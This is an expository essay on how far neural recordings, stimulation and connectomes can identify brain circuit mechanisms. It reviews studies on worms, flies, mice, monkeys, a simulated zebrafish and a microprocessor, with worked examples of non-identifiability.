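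Under these conditions, any two models that produce the same recordings are related by an affine map, x̂ = Mx + c, where M is an invertible matrix and c is a constant shift. The map can stretch, rotate or shear the latent variables, but it cannot bend them. It preserves the number of stable states and how quickly activity fades, so passive recordings can determine both.

What it leaves open is which variable influences which. For example, suppose there are two latent variables with equal, independent noise. Each keeps half its value from one step to the next, and x₁ also adds 0.4 of its value to x₂. The matrix for g is then

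[0.5, 0; 0.4, 0.5]

where the zero means that x₂ has no influence on x₁. If we rotate the variables by 45 degrees, the matrix becomes

[0.3, −0.2; 0.2, 0.7]

Now the two variables influence each other in a negative feedback loop. The rotation does not change the noise, and a matching change in f keeps the recorded activity the same. Even with an endless recording, an observer could not tell whether influence runs one way or in a loop.

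Hard interventions remove this ambiguity. When the experimenter sets x₁, it stops depending on the past, while x₂ still depends on the past as before. Both rotated variables are mixtures of x₁ and x₂, so neither stops depending on the past, and the rotated model no longer fits. The paper proves that this works for any number of latent variables if, for every pair, some intervention acts on one and not the other, and if the circuit can reach every latent state both with and without stimulation. Only the numbering, units and zero points of the variables then remain undetermined. Ten interventions on suitably chosen groups are enough for 1,000 latent variables, because each variable can belong to a different combination of the ten groups.

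The guarantee covers only the states that the circuit visits during the experiment. In the paper's simulations of a system with two stable states, recovery of the latent variables was close to chance without stimulation and nearly perfect with about 600 interventions. The usual measure of fit, how well the model reconstructs recorded activity, was nearly perfect throughout. Pulses of varied strength worked better than pulses of one strength, and identical pulses at regular intervals worked worst.

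The researchers also applied the method to real brains. In a person with epilepsy, they withheld every trial from one stimulation site and predicted the responses there. The predictions correlated with the recorded responses at 0.71, compared with 0.37 for a linear version of the model. However, this was a single patient, and the withheld site was only 3.5 millimetres from one used in training. Nobody knows the true latent variables in that brain, so the result tests the model's predictions but not its mechanism. The theorem may not apply to such data, because an electrical pulse may add to a neuron's other inputs without cutting them off. In simulations, the method still worked to some extent with weaker interventions.

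### Predicting the effect of light in mice

A researcher can also leave stimulation data out of the fitting and use them to test the fitted model. Suppose two brain areas, A and B, are always either both active or both silent, and both are active in 75 per cent of trials. Either of two circuits could produce these recordings. In the one-way circuit, A receives an outside input in 75 per cent of trials and always activates B. In the two-way circuit, each area independently receives an outside input in 50 per cent of trials and always activates the other, so at least one area receives an input in 75 per cent of trials. If an experimenter silences B, A is still active in 75 per cent of trials in the one-way circuit but in only 50 per cent in the two-way circuit.

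In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues ran a teacher-student test on a more realistic version of this problem. They simulated two circuits of 500 spiking neurons, one with connections only from area A to area B and the other with connections in both directions, and tuned them so that each neuron had almost the same average activity in both. They then fitted two kinds of student network to recordings made without stimulation. One was a generic network in which any neuron could excite or inhibit any other. The other used spiking neurons and followed some rules of cortical anatomy. Each neuron either excited or inhibited all its targets (Dale's law), inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, and the fitting procedure discouraged connections between areas.

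The team did the same with 1,500 neurons in six cortical areas, drawn from recordings of 18 mice that had learned to lick for water after a touch to a whisker. The test data came from sessions in which experimenters used light to silence one area at a time while the mouse did the task.

| | Generic student | Student with anatomical rules |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated circuits (one-way, two-way): mismatch in activity without light | 0.16, 0.17 | 0.19, 0.18 |
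| Simulated circuits (one-way, two-way): mismatch in activity with light | 1.15, 1.22 | 0.25, 0.28 |
| Simulated circuits: average error in the predicted effect of light on the response rate | 48.5 percentage points | 7 percentage points |
| Mice: mismatch in activity without light | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Mice: average error in the predicted effect of light on licking | 21 percentage points | 16 percentage points |

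The generic student fitted the ordinary activity slightly better in every case but predicted the effects of light worse. A researcher who chose between the two by their fit to passive recordings would have picked the wrong one.

Dale's law and local inhibition accounted for most of the improvement. In these experiments, light silences an area by activating its inhibitory neurons. In a generic student, some of those neurons may have had excitatory connections, or connections to other areas, because this made no difference to the fit. Using spiking neurons made little difference, perhaps because the light affected a whole area for a long time.

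The improvement in mice was modest, and an error of 16 percentage points is still large. The better model also underestimated the effect of silencing three of the six areas. Sourmpis and colleagues say that their method is not suitable for recovering individual synapses. The mouse result supports the narrower claim that general facts about anatomy rule out some of the wrong circuits that fit passive recordings.

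### A map of signals in the worm

In the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, researchers can come much closer to stimulating every neuron. The worm has 302 neurons, and anatomists have mapped their connections in several animals. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

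In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The team calls these pairs functionally connected, but these are effective connections. The shortest anatomical route between the two neurons averaged 2.1 steps.

The map partly agreed with the anatomy. Neurons with a direct anatomical connection were more likely to be functionally connected than neurons without one, and the likelihood fell as the shortest anatomical route between two neurons became longer. But many directly connected pairs showed no response, and the test was strict enough for the team to classify them as not functionally connected. Some of these connections may be inhibitory, which could explain the missing responses, because inhibition is visible only if the receiving neuron is already active.

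For a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues built a simulation from the connectome that included every anatomical route. They set the strength of each connection from the number of synapses and its sign from gene expression. The R² between predicted and measured responses was below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average. When they instead fitted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to the measured responses, the agreement improved but was still poor.

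Part of the reason is that neurons also communicate without synapses, by releasing chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding fluid, and a connectome does not show these signals. The researchers repeated the experiment in mutant worms that lack a protein needed for one common form of this release. The mutants' responses matched the anatomy somewhat better. In 53 pairs of neurons, normal worms had a functional connection and mutants did not, so those pairs may signal only through this kind of release.

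The neuron RID has few outgoing synapses, and the shortest anatomical routes from it to three types of neuron need two or three steps. Those routes depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four connectomes. Yet all three types responded strongly to RID in normal worms and weakly or not at all in mutants. They also have receptors for chemicals that RID releases. Many of these signals arrived within seconds, as fast as the other responses in the atlas, so they are not simply a slow background influence.

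The simulation may have used the wrong equations or time constants for the neurons, so the poor agreement does not prove that the connectome is uninformative. But *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores* cites several other studies that found a weak or inconsistent match between wiring and activity. Randi and colleagues also found that their map was better than the anatomy at predicting which neurons are active together without stimulation.

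In any stimulation experiment, the stimulus may also activate the target neuron's neighbour, and the experimenter will then credit the target with the neighbour's effects. The team reduced this risk by focusing the light on a spot about the size of a worm neuron. They also had to add many genes to the worms, which slowed them to at most a fifth of their normal speed, so their signals may differ from those in ordinary worms.

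In the linear network, calculating the direct connections from R, using W = I − R⁻¹, requires every entry of R and can magnify errors. The worm map is missing a third of the pairs that this calculation would need. Randi and colleagues suggest that inferring direct connections might also require clearer signals than theirs.

### From a wiring diagram to activity in the fly

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, had more success with a connectome. They modelled the part of the fruit fly's brain that detects visual motion, with 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from electron microscopy and inferred the sign of each connection from the neurotransmitters and receptors the cells produce.

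The team did not know the cells' electrical properties or the strength of individual synapses, so they assumed that all neurons of the same type have the same properties, and that ten synapses between two types are twice as strong as five. This left 734 unknown numbers: a resting voltage and a time constant for each type of neuron, and the strength of one synapse for each pair of connected types. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million.

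The researchers adjusted the 734 numbers until the network could estimate how objects moved in short film clips. They used no recordings of neurons in this fitting, which they repeated 50 times from different starting points. They then compared the ten best models with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

Biologists already knew whether each of 32 neuron types responds more to increasing or decreasing light. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32. The models also correctly predicted that the neuron types T4 and T5 respond to motion in a particular direction and that their main input types do not.

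Models with the real connectome and random values for the 734 numbers also did well on increases and decreases in light, so the wiring and signs must account for most of that success. But these models did poorly on the direction of motion. Models that learned the task with only a coarse diagram, which showed which types of cell connect but not which cells, also predicted activity poorly. For the direction of motion, at least, the team needed both the detailed connectome and the task.

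Even both together did not give a unique answer. The 50 models fell into three groups according to the behaviour of a subtype called T4c, which in real flies responds to upward motion:

| Response of T4c in the model | Average error on the task |
|---|---|
| Upward motion (correct) | 5.297 |
| Downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The group of models with the correct preference did best at the task, but the group with the opposite preference was only 0.4 per cent worse. In the models in the second group, two of the neuron types that inhibit T4c had also swapped their preferences for light and dark. Recording T4c and rejecting the models that predict it wrongly therefore also identifies the correct light and dark preferences of those two types.

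Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that the connectome was so useful because most pairs of neurons have no connection, which leaves fewer connection strengths to find. They tested this with pairs of artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits. They gave the second network in each pair the first network's wiring diagram, but not its connection strengths, and trained it on the same task. The median correlation between corresponding neurons' responses to the same images was 0.85 when 10 per cent of the possible connections existed, and 0.38 when 80 per cent did.

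When the student also had rough measurements of the strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. The fly model falls between these two cases because synapse counts give relative, but not absolute, strengths within each pair of types.

The fly and worm results contrast sharply, but the two studies tested different things. Lappalainen's team mostly predicted which kinds of image a neuron responds to most strongly, in a very regular circuit whose task is well understood. Randi's team compared the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons across a whole head, with no task to help determine the unknowns. The fly model also leaves out electrical synapses and diffusing chemicals, so its success cannot show that these are unimportant elsewhere.

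### The same wiring with different cells

For many circuits, nobody knows the task well enough to train a model on it. In *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) asked what a connectome and some recordings can reveal about such circuits. In their teacher-student test, the student network had the teacher network's exact connectivity matrix but not its cell properties, such as each neuron's gain. They fitted the student to the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons and checked whether it also predicted the activity of the rest.

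A small example shows why the connectome alone is not enough. Divide N neurons into two equal groups. Neurons in the same group excite each other with strength 1/N, and neurons in different groups inhibit each other with the same strength. Suppose neuron j converts its activity into a firing rate of gⱼ tanh(xⱼ), where gⱼ is its gain. The activity soon settles into a pattern in which one group has activity κ and the other −κ, and

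dκ/dt = −κ + G tanh(κ)

where G is the average gain of all the neurons. If G is 0.8, the activity always dies away. If G is 2, it settles at about 1.9 or −1.9 and stays there, so the circuit can remember one of two things. The wiring diagram is the same in both cases.

Recording one neuron is enough to tell these cases apart, whether the circuit has 1,000 neurons or a million, because κ is the only thing that varies. If that neuron's activity settles at 1.9, every neuron in its group is at 1.9 and every neuron in the other group is at −1.9. Without the connectome, the observer would not know which neurons belong to which group and could not predict the other neurons' activity.

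Real circuits are more complicated, but Beiran and Litwin-Kumar found the same pattern. The number of neurons researchers must record depends on the dimensionality of the activity, meaning how many independent quantities like κ it takes to describe it, rather than on the size of the circuit. Two of their teacher networks were based on fly connectomes, one for movement in the larva and one for the adult's sense of direction. Given recordings from a few neurons, student networks with the connectome predicted the activity of the others well above chance, while those without it failed. Researchers can also use the theory to identify the most useful neurons to record.

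In a 2024 talk to the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar, *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran said that the connectome often does not determine a network's dynamics, even when the network performs a known task. The fly models with the wrong T4c response are an example. Recordings from a small subset of neurons could remove the ambiguity.

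A model can predict the activity without recovering the circuit's whole organisation. In the two-group example, the activity depends only on the average gain. If two neurons have gains of 1 and 3, they could swap gains, or both could have a gain of 2, and recordings of κ would not reveal the difference. A drug that affected only one of the two neurons might reveal it.

### Connections that change

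A connectome shows the connections at the moment the animal died, but synapses change with experience. Randi and colleagues give the example of the fly's compass circuit, which is part of the direction system that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar used as a teacher. Neuromodulators can also strengthen some connections and weaken others without altering the wiring diagram.

Changing synapses are a problem for stimulation too, because mapping a circuit takes time. In the worm experiment, the stimuli were 30 seconds apart, so activating each of the 188 neurons in the head once would take 94 minutes, but no recording lasted more than 40. The researchers therefore had to combine results from many worms, and the same pair of neurons could respond with a different strength, timing or even sign from one trial or animal to the next. An average of these responses may not describe any individual worm, just as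 the average of Golowasch and colleagues' model neurons did not behave like any of them.

The fly model has a similar limitation. Lappalainen and colleagues combined partial reconstructions from two sets of microscope images and repeated the resulting pattern across the whole eye. The model's 734 fitted parameters therefore describe a typical fly, and a particular fly's circuit may differ because of how it grew or what it learned.

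## What a model that predicts brain activity shows

Researchers usually test a model of brain activity on recordings they didn't use to fit it. If it predicts them well, many then study it as a stand-in for the brain. In Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain* (2022), the computational neuroscientist Tatiana Engel described the assumption behind this practice, that a model which predicts a system's data very well should work similarly to the system. The mouse experiments with light already give a reason to doubt this, since the model that fitted ordinary activity better was worse at predicting the effects of light. Several teams have tested the assumption more directly by fitting models to simulated data whose mechanism they knew.

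### Good predictions from the wrong landscape

Genkin and Engel (2020), in *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, simulated spikes from a system with one hidden quantity, x, which sets the firing rate. The value of x moves like a ball on a landscape Φ(x):

dx/dt = −D dΦ/dx + noise

The ball rolls downhill, while noise, whose strength also depends on D, pushes it randomly. A valley is a state in which the activity tends to stay. The fitting program could give the landscape any continuous shape, so its search could cover a huge range of hypotheses about the dynamics.

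The program adjusted the landscape step by step to make the simulated spikes more probable. Partway through, the landscape closely matched the true one. As the fitting continued, the landscape developed features that the true system did not have, but its predictions of new data hardly changed. The model with the best predictions was close to the truth in some simulated datasets but had false features in others, because the data used to choose it were also noisy.

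Suppose the true model scores 1 point higher on average than a model with an extra valley, but the difference has a standard deviation of 5 points across datasets. The wrong model scores higher in about 42 per cent of datasets. With 100 times as much data, the average difference grows to 100 points but the standard deviation grows only to 50, so the wrong model scores higher in about 2 per cent.

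More data also helped in Genkin and Engel's simulations. The program reliably found the true landscape when they gave it fresh data at every step, which mimics an unlimited recording. Their result is therefore an example of practical non-identifiability and does not support Schierwagen's "in principle" claim.

Their remedy is to fit one landscape to each half of a recording and compare the two at equal levels of complexity, because true features recur in every sample of data while noise differs. Simple landscapes from the two halves agree, but beyond some level of complexity they diverge, so the researchers keep the most complex landscape on which the halves still agree. In simulations, this landscape closely matched the true one. They then applied the method to neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys, which switch between vigorous and faint firing. The landscape had two valleys, which suggests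 that the activity jumps between two states rather than just fluctuating around one.

Comparing the two halves of the data removes errors that come from chance, but not errors that affect both halves equally. The false attractors that Qian and colleagues found when some neurons were hidden can appear even with unlimited data, so they could pass this test.

### Do decision neurons ramp or jump?

A dispute about how monkeys make decisions shows the risk of comparing only two models. In a standard experiment, a monkey watches moving dots and reports their direction with an eye movement. In the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the cortex, the average firing rate of many neurons rises gradually before the choice. The usual explanation is drift-diffusion, in which a noisy signal drifts towards a threshold as evidence accumulates.

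In 2015, Kenneth Latimer and colleagues asked whether the gradual rise was an artefact of averaging across trials. Suppose a neuron jumps from 10 to 50 spikes per second at a random moment in a one-second trial, with every moment equally likely. After t seconds it has jumped in a fraction t of the trials, so its average rate is 10 + 40t. The average is a steady ramp, although the rate jumps in every trial. It is hard to tell a jump from a ramp in a single trial because there are so few spikes. A neuron firing at random at 30 spikes per second averages three spikes in a tenth of a second, but often produces one or five.

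Latimer's team found that a jumping model matched the neurons better than a ramping model. In a published comment, Shadlen and colleagues discussed other tasks, the link between neural activity and behaviour, and extensions of the standard models. Latimer, Yates and colleagues replied in *Response to Comment on "Single-trial spike trains in parietal cortex"* that these points did not bear on their findings.

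Zoltowski and colleagues (2019) then extended both models and found that a nonlinear ramping model accounted for roughly as many neurons as the jumping model did. For many neurons, the fitted ramps also fluctuated so much that they were harder to distinguish from jumps.

Similar comparisons have been inconclusive elsewhere. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* classified about half of single trials as ramps and half as steps, although other evidence in the study favoured slow ramps. Chandramouli Chandrasekaran, a neuroscientist who works with Engel, told Nautilus that incidental variations in neural activity can make data from one model look like data from the other. A comparison can also favour one model over another when both are wrong.

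Recording many neurons at once makes single trials easier to interpret. In *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, Steinemann, Stine and colleagues (2024) combined the activity of many LIP neurons into a weighted average on each trial. This signal followed drift-diffusion and approximated the quantity that determines the monkey's choice and response time. Talluri and Nienborg's (2024) commentary, *Tracking the evolution of a single choice*, describes the result as further evidence for drift-diffusion. The result is weaker evidence about individual neurons, because an average over neurons whose activity jumps at different moments could also rise gradually.

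In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) fitted a flexible landscape instead of choosing between a ramping model and a jumping model. They studied two monkeys that touched a target to report whether a checkerboard had more red or more green squares. On such a landscape, steady ramping corresponds to a ball rolling down a straight slope, and jumping corresponds to a ball that sits in a valley until noise pushes it over a barrier. The fitted landscape sloped smoothly towards the correct choice but had a barrier on the way to the wrong one, so it matched neither model.

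The model also let each neuron's firing rate depend on x in its own way. Earlier models assumed that the rate always rises or always falls as x increases. Genkin and colleagues suggest that this assumption may be why neurons seemed to divide equally into rampers and jumpers. They then fitted one shared x to all the neurons in a recording session. Although the fitting did not use the monkeys' choices, x predicted them with a median accuracy of 90 per cent in one monkey and 73 per cent in the other.

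The evidence now favours drift-diffusion for the population signal in LIP, but the landscape in premotor cortex fits neither of the original models. Both results may be right, since they come from different brain areas and tasks. There may also be more than one signal to explain. *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations* (2026) recorded 3,566 LIP neurons while monkeys reported first when they had decided and then what they had decided.

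Even a correct landscape would not reveal how the circuit is wired. Genkin and colleagues showed that two different networks can produce the same decision dynamics. In one, two separate groups of excitatory neurons compete through a group of inhibitory neurons. In the other, the connections that produce the competition are distributed across the whole network. Individual neurons respond differently in the two networks, so recording from them could help to tell the circuits apart.

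### A simulated zebrafish

*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski, 2026) tested whether an automated search for the best predictor of neural activity would find the right connections. The data came from a simulated larval zebrafish that swims in response to moving stripes. The modelled part of its circuit has 36 units in three stages. Eight units receive visual input, 24 combine their signals, and four control swimming and turning. The researchers recorded every unit's activity under four patterns of motion and kept one pattern back to test how well the models generalised.

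A language model wrote and repeatedly revised programs that predict the circuit's next state. In one search, it had no information about the wiring. In another, it had a table showing which first-stage units connect to which second-stage units, but not the strength or sign of any connection. It also had a description of the three stages, including the fact that second-stage units do not connect to one another. The table below compares the best program from each search. Activity ranges from 0 to 1. The last row shows the total error in how strongly each unit affects every other unit at the next step.

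| | Without wiring information | With wiring information |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on familiar patterns of motion | 0.00005 | 0.00001 |
| Average error on the new pattern | 0.13995 | 0.00027 |
| Error in effective connections | 8.33 | 0.26 |

The first model predicted familiar activity almost perfectly, but it largely missed the connections from the first stage to the second. Instead, it connected second-stage units to each other, and the simulated fish has no such connections. The second model recovered the signs and relative strengths of the real connections.

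A circuit of two units shows how a false connection can predict so well. Suppose unit E keeps 99 per cent of its activity from one step to the next and adds 1 per cent of the visual input u, while unit L copies E:

E(t) = 0.99E(t − 1) + 0.01u(t),  L(t) = E(t)

In a rival model, L has no connection from E and sustains its own activity:

L(t) = 0.99L(t − 1) + 0.01u(t)

If L and E start at the same value, the two models produce identical activity for every visual input, so passive recording cannot distinguish them. Silencing E would distinguish them, because L would go silent only in the true circuit. In the simulated zebrafish, second-stage units combine several inputs nonlinearly, so a shortcut like this could work for familiar motion but fail for a new pattern. This may explain the first model's large error.

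A researcher who chose from the table by error on familiar motion would have picked the right model, since the model with wiring information had a lower error there too. But error on familiar motion was a poor guide for choosing among models without wiring information. The 50 best of these had a median error of about 0.008 on the new pattern, while the one with the best score on familiar motion had an error of 0.14, about 17 times as large.

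This was a favourable case for recovering the connections, because Lueckmann and colleagues recorded every unit without measurement noise. They leave partial and noisier recordings for future work.

### When the inputs are missing

The zebrafish study also tested whether the true circuit model could predict future activity from past activity alone, with its visual input set to zero. The model's error was larger than that of a naive rule that repeats the last recorded value.

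Unit E in the example shows why. If the visual input stays at 1, E also settles at 1. The naive rule correctly predicts that E will still be at 1 after 100 steps. The true equation with its input set to zero predicts 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A researcher who ranked models by their errors would therefore reject the true equation. When Lueckmann and colleagues restored the visual input, the true model's error fell to the limit of the computer's precision.

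A researcher could instead let the model infer the missing input, but the problem may then have more than one solution. Suppose the activity x follows dx/dt = f(x) + u, where the input u is unknown. Any other function g fits the same recording exactly if its input is dx/dt − g(x). For example, activity that stays at 1 could sustain itself without input, or it could be decaying while a constant input replaces what it loses. No amount of recording can distinguish these explanations unless the researcher knows something about the input.

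Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2026) call this failure "dynamical misattribution" in *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*. Their toolkit provides simulated data from networks trained on tasks such as storing three bits of memory or controlling an arm. It scores models on how well they reproduce the activity, whether they contain features that the true system lacks, and whether they infer the right inputs. Separate scores are necessary because, as Versteeg and colleagues note, models with invented features often reproduce activity better than models without them. But a model's internal activity and inputs can be compared with the true ones only in a simulation, so a good score does not guarantee that the same method will be right about a brain.

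For real recordings, Lueckmann and colleagues propose using a connectome to identify the sensory neurons, then predicting downstream activity from the recorded activity of those neurons. This replaces an unknown input with a measured one, at least for the senses recorded.

### Would a comparison pick the right architecture?

A researcher may only want to know what kind of network the brain most resembles. Benchmarks such as Brain-Score rank artificial networks by how well they predict recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) found in *System Identification of Neural Systems* that very different networks get almost the same score. In three of the four visual areas they examined, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03.

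The networks might all be equally good models of the brain, or the method might be unable to distinguish between them. To find out which, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with an artificial network of known architecture and compared six candidate networks with it. One candidate had the same architecture but, in nearly all cases, different starting weights. If the method works, that candidate should score highest.

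The first comparison used linear regression, which predicts each unit in the target network from a weighted sum of the units in a candidate. For most layers, the candidate with the target's architecture predicted best. But for several layers of ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, the best predictor was CORnet-S, a recurrent network. This mistake matters because neuroscientists have cited the better predictions of recurrent networks as part of the evidence that the visual system relies on recurrent connections.

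A second measure, centred kernel alignment, compares networks by how similar each one's responses are from one image to another. The right architecture scored highest for every target tested, though some wrong candidates scored nearly as high. Realistic images made the networks easier to tell apart than textures and noise did, and recording every unit also helped.

These tests were unusually easy, because the exact architecture was among the candidates and the data had no noise. Nobody expects a current model to match the brain so closely, so Han and colleagues also asked whether the method could identify a broad type of computation when no candidate matched exactly. They compared 12 convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across an image, with 14 transformers, which use attention to combine information from different parts of it. The two types did not differ significantly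 in 10 of the three target networks' 54 layers with linear regression, or in 15 with centred kernel alignment.

The average scores of the two types differed in most layers, but the scores of individual networks overlapped in almost every layer. A researcher who tested only one or two networks of each type could easily choose the wrong type.

Better models may not solve this, because the scores are already close to their ceiling. The network AlexNet predicts the monkey recordings about as well as it predicts another AlexNet with different starting weights. Han and colleagues suggest checking the anatomy separately and designing images for which the rival architectures predict different responses. For example, in some layers, distant parts of an image should interact in a densely connected network but not in one with only local connections. The zebrafish study extends their approach to a circuit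 based on findings from real fish and also shows that good predictions can come from the wrong mechanism.

### Testing a surrogate brain

In *Artificial intelligence as a surrogate brain*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) review models fitted to one person's recordings to predict how that person's brain activity will change. They call such a model a surrogate brain and want researchers to check that the fitting problem is well-posed. Mathematical proofs are seldom available for large nonlinear models, so they recommend numerical tests.

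To test whether a solution is unique, researchers can refit the model from many starting points and check whether equally good fits have the same parameters. The 50 fits of the fly's visual system, for example, fell into three groups. To test stability, researchers can add noise to the data and refit the model.

Refitting a model from different starting weights can reveal that the data don't determine the weights. Suppose the data require only that the two-input neuron's weights add up to 2. Gradient descent on the error then reaches (1, 1) if it starts at (0, 0), but (2.5, −0.5) if it starts at (2, −1).

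Regularisation can hide this disagreement. With a small penalty on large weights, the program ends near (1, 1) from every starting point, so the model passes both tests even if the true weights are (0, 2). Passing the refitting test may therefore only mean that every fit used the same assumption, although failing it is good evidence that the solution is not unique.

Zhang and colleagues exempt "black-box" models, such as large neural networks, from the requirement for unique and stable parameters, because many different sets of weights can give the same predictions and the weights usually have no biological meaning. They would judge these models by how well they predict, resist noise and generalise, but they still want the models' internal representations to be stable.

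Exempting a black-box model from the uniqueness test is reasonable if the model only has to predict. But Zhang and colleagues also suggest changing a surrogate's connection weights, or its balance of excitation and inhibition, to learn what these do in the brain. If many sets of weights fit equally well but respond differently to the change, the result tells us only about the fitted model. A black-box model exempt from the uniqueness test therefore can't support such conclusions about the brain without other evidence.

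### When prediction and control are enough

Many people who build these models do not need the right mechanism. Whether a wrong one causes trouble depends on how they use the model. If a device always drives both inputs of the two-input neuron equally, the weights (1, 1) and (0, 2) predict the same response, so either pair works. If the device drives only the first input, (1, 1) predicts a response of 1 and (0, 2) predicts no response.

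Prediction can be enough for a brain-computer interface, which must decode an intended movement accurately from neural activity but does not need information about which neurons connect to which. Han and colleagues also accept that models which approximate neural responses well are valuable for some applications, and cite work on designing images to control neural activity.

Control can also succeed with an imperfect model if the device keeps measuring the result. Zhang and colleagues describe a model of epileptic activity that updates as new data arrive and uses its predictions to choose the next stimulation. Such a controller can correct some of its mistakes after each measurement, so it mainly needs to predict the near future under the kinds of stimulation it uses. Zhang and colleagues also propose using surrogates to decide where, when and at what settings to stimulate a patient's brain.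 Testing a surrogate on passive recordings is not enough for those decisions, because it has to predict how the brain responds to stimulation.

Epilepsy surgery requires more, because removing tissue is irreversible and the patient's earlier recordings do not show its effects. Zhang and colleagues describe checking a surrogate by comparing where it locates the source of seizures with the tissue surgeons removed. The comparison is most informative when the operation stopped the seizures, since otherwise the surgeons may have removed the wrong area.

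The surgeon needs to know reliably which tissue to remove, and it may be possible to identify that tissue even if the connection strengths can't be uniquely determined. Researchers can refit the model from many starting points and check whether every good fit points to the same tissue. If the fits disagree, the recordings and the model's assumptions are not enough to guide the operation, however well each fit predicts the patient's ordinary brain activity.

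## Why a fully known circuit can remain unexplained

Even if recordings, stimulation and anatomy together revealed every connection in a circuit and every property of its neurons, researchers might still be unable to explain what the circuit does or how its parts work together to do it. This knowledge would solve the inverse problem, and a computer could then calculate how the circuit would behave under any conditions. Schierwagen's claim about activity and organisation concerns only the inverse problem, but he argues separately that brains are hard to explain.

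### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64 computers. An earlier team had photographed the chip under a microscope and traced the wiring of its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. That team also wrote a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire while the chip runs old video games. Jonas and Kording therefore had the chip's complete wiring and activity, and could alter any transistor.

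Engineers can explain this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that control the other modules. Some modules, called registers, store numbers. Another does arithmetic using adders, which are built from logic gates, each made of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience methods would lead towards this description.

Jonas and Kording disabled the processor's transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 had no effect. Another 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would be a mistake to call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". For example, if a transistor matters only when the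 chip adds large numbers, only a game that does so while starting up will need it.

Jonas and Kording also treated each transistor's switch from off to on as a spike and plotted how often each transistor "fired" at different levels of screen brightness. A few transistors fired much more at some levels than at others, like neurons in the visual cortex. Jonas and Kording knew that the five transistors they plotted were not directly related to brightness. The pattern probably arose because both the brightness and the chip's activity changed from one stage of the game to another.

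Pairs of transistors were only weakly correlated, yet large groups were far more coordinated than independent transistors would be. Recordings from real neurons show the same pattern. Weak correlations can add up to a large effect. If 64 units have equal variances and every pair has a correlation of 0.02, their total activity has more than twice the variance it would have if they were independent. Because such different systems produce this pattern, it reveals little about what a circuit computes.

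Granger causality estimates influences from activity. Region X "Granger-causes" region Y if X's past activity improves predictions of Y beyond what Y's own past allows. Jonas and Kording applied a version of this method to the average activity of five regions of the chip. It correctly detected the registers' influence on the accumulator, another store for numbers. But it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

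Granger causality failed at the inverse problem because it got some of the influences wrong. Disabling transistors gave accurate results but did not explain the chip. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, some of which closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real and important, but finding them reveals little about how the chip processes information.

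The test put the methods at a disadvantage in some ways. Jonas and Kording observed the chip only while it started three games, and they did not control which instructions it executed. They say that disabling transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation, and that they could have searched for adders if they had known to expect them. They also warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. A processor reads its games from a separate memory, whereas an animal's skills depend partly on the connections between its neurons, so damage to a brain might reveal more about a particular skill.

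The processor is a convenient test case because engineers already agree on how to explain it. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that test cases chosen for their simplicity may favour methods that find only the simple mechanisms researchers already expect. Trained artificial networks avoid this bias, but there is usually no agreed explanation of them to check the results against.

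### Naming the function of a small network

The chip has thousands of parts, but much smaller circuits can also be hard to explain. In *Neural system prediction and identification challenge*, Vlachos, Zaytsev and colleagues (2013) designed small networks of simulated spiking neurons to perform particular functions, such as logical operations. They told participants every connection and neuron property, gave them a website for stimulating the neurons and recording their activity, and asked them to identify each network's function.

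In a trial with twenty mathematicians, engineers, physicists and biologists who had experience in neuroscience, only one participant came close to identifying a network's function. The participant did this by studying the connectivity matrix of a seven-neuron network, at first without looking at its activity, but the same strategy failed on the other networks. The trial shows that experts can fail to explain a very small circuit even when they have complete data on it and the website can calculate its response to any stimulus they choose. However, the trial was small and does not prove that the functions were impossible to find.

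The team's worked example has six neurons. Two have only outgoing connections, which suggests they are the inputs. Stimulating either one alone makes a third neuron fire rapidly, but stimulating both does not. If rapid firing means 1 and slow firing means 0, the network computes "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1.

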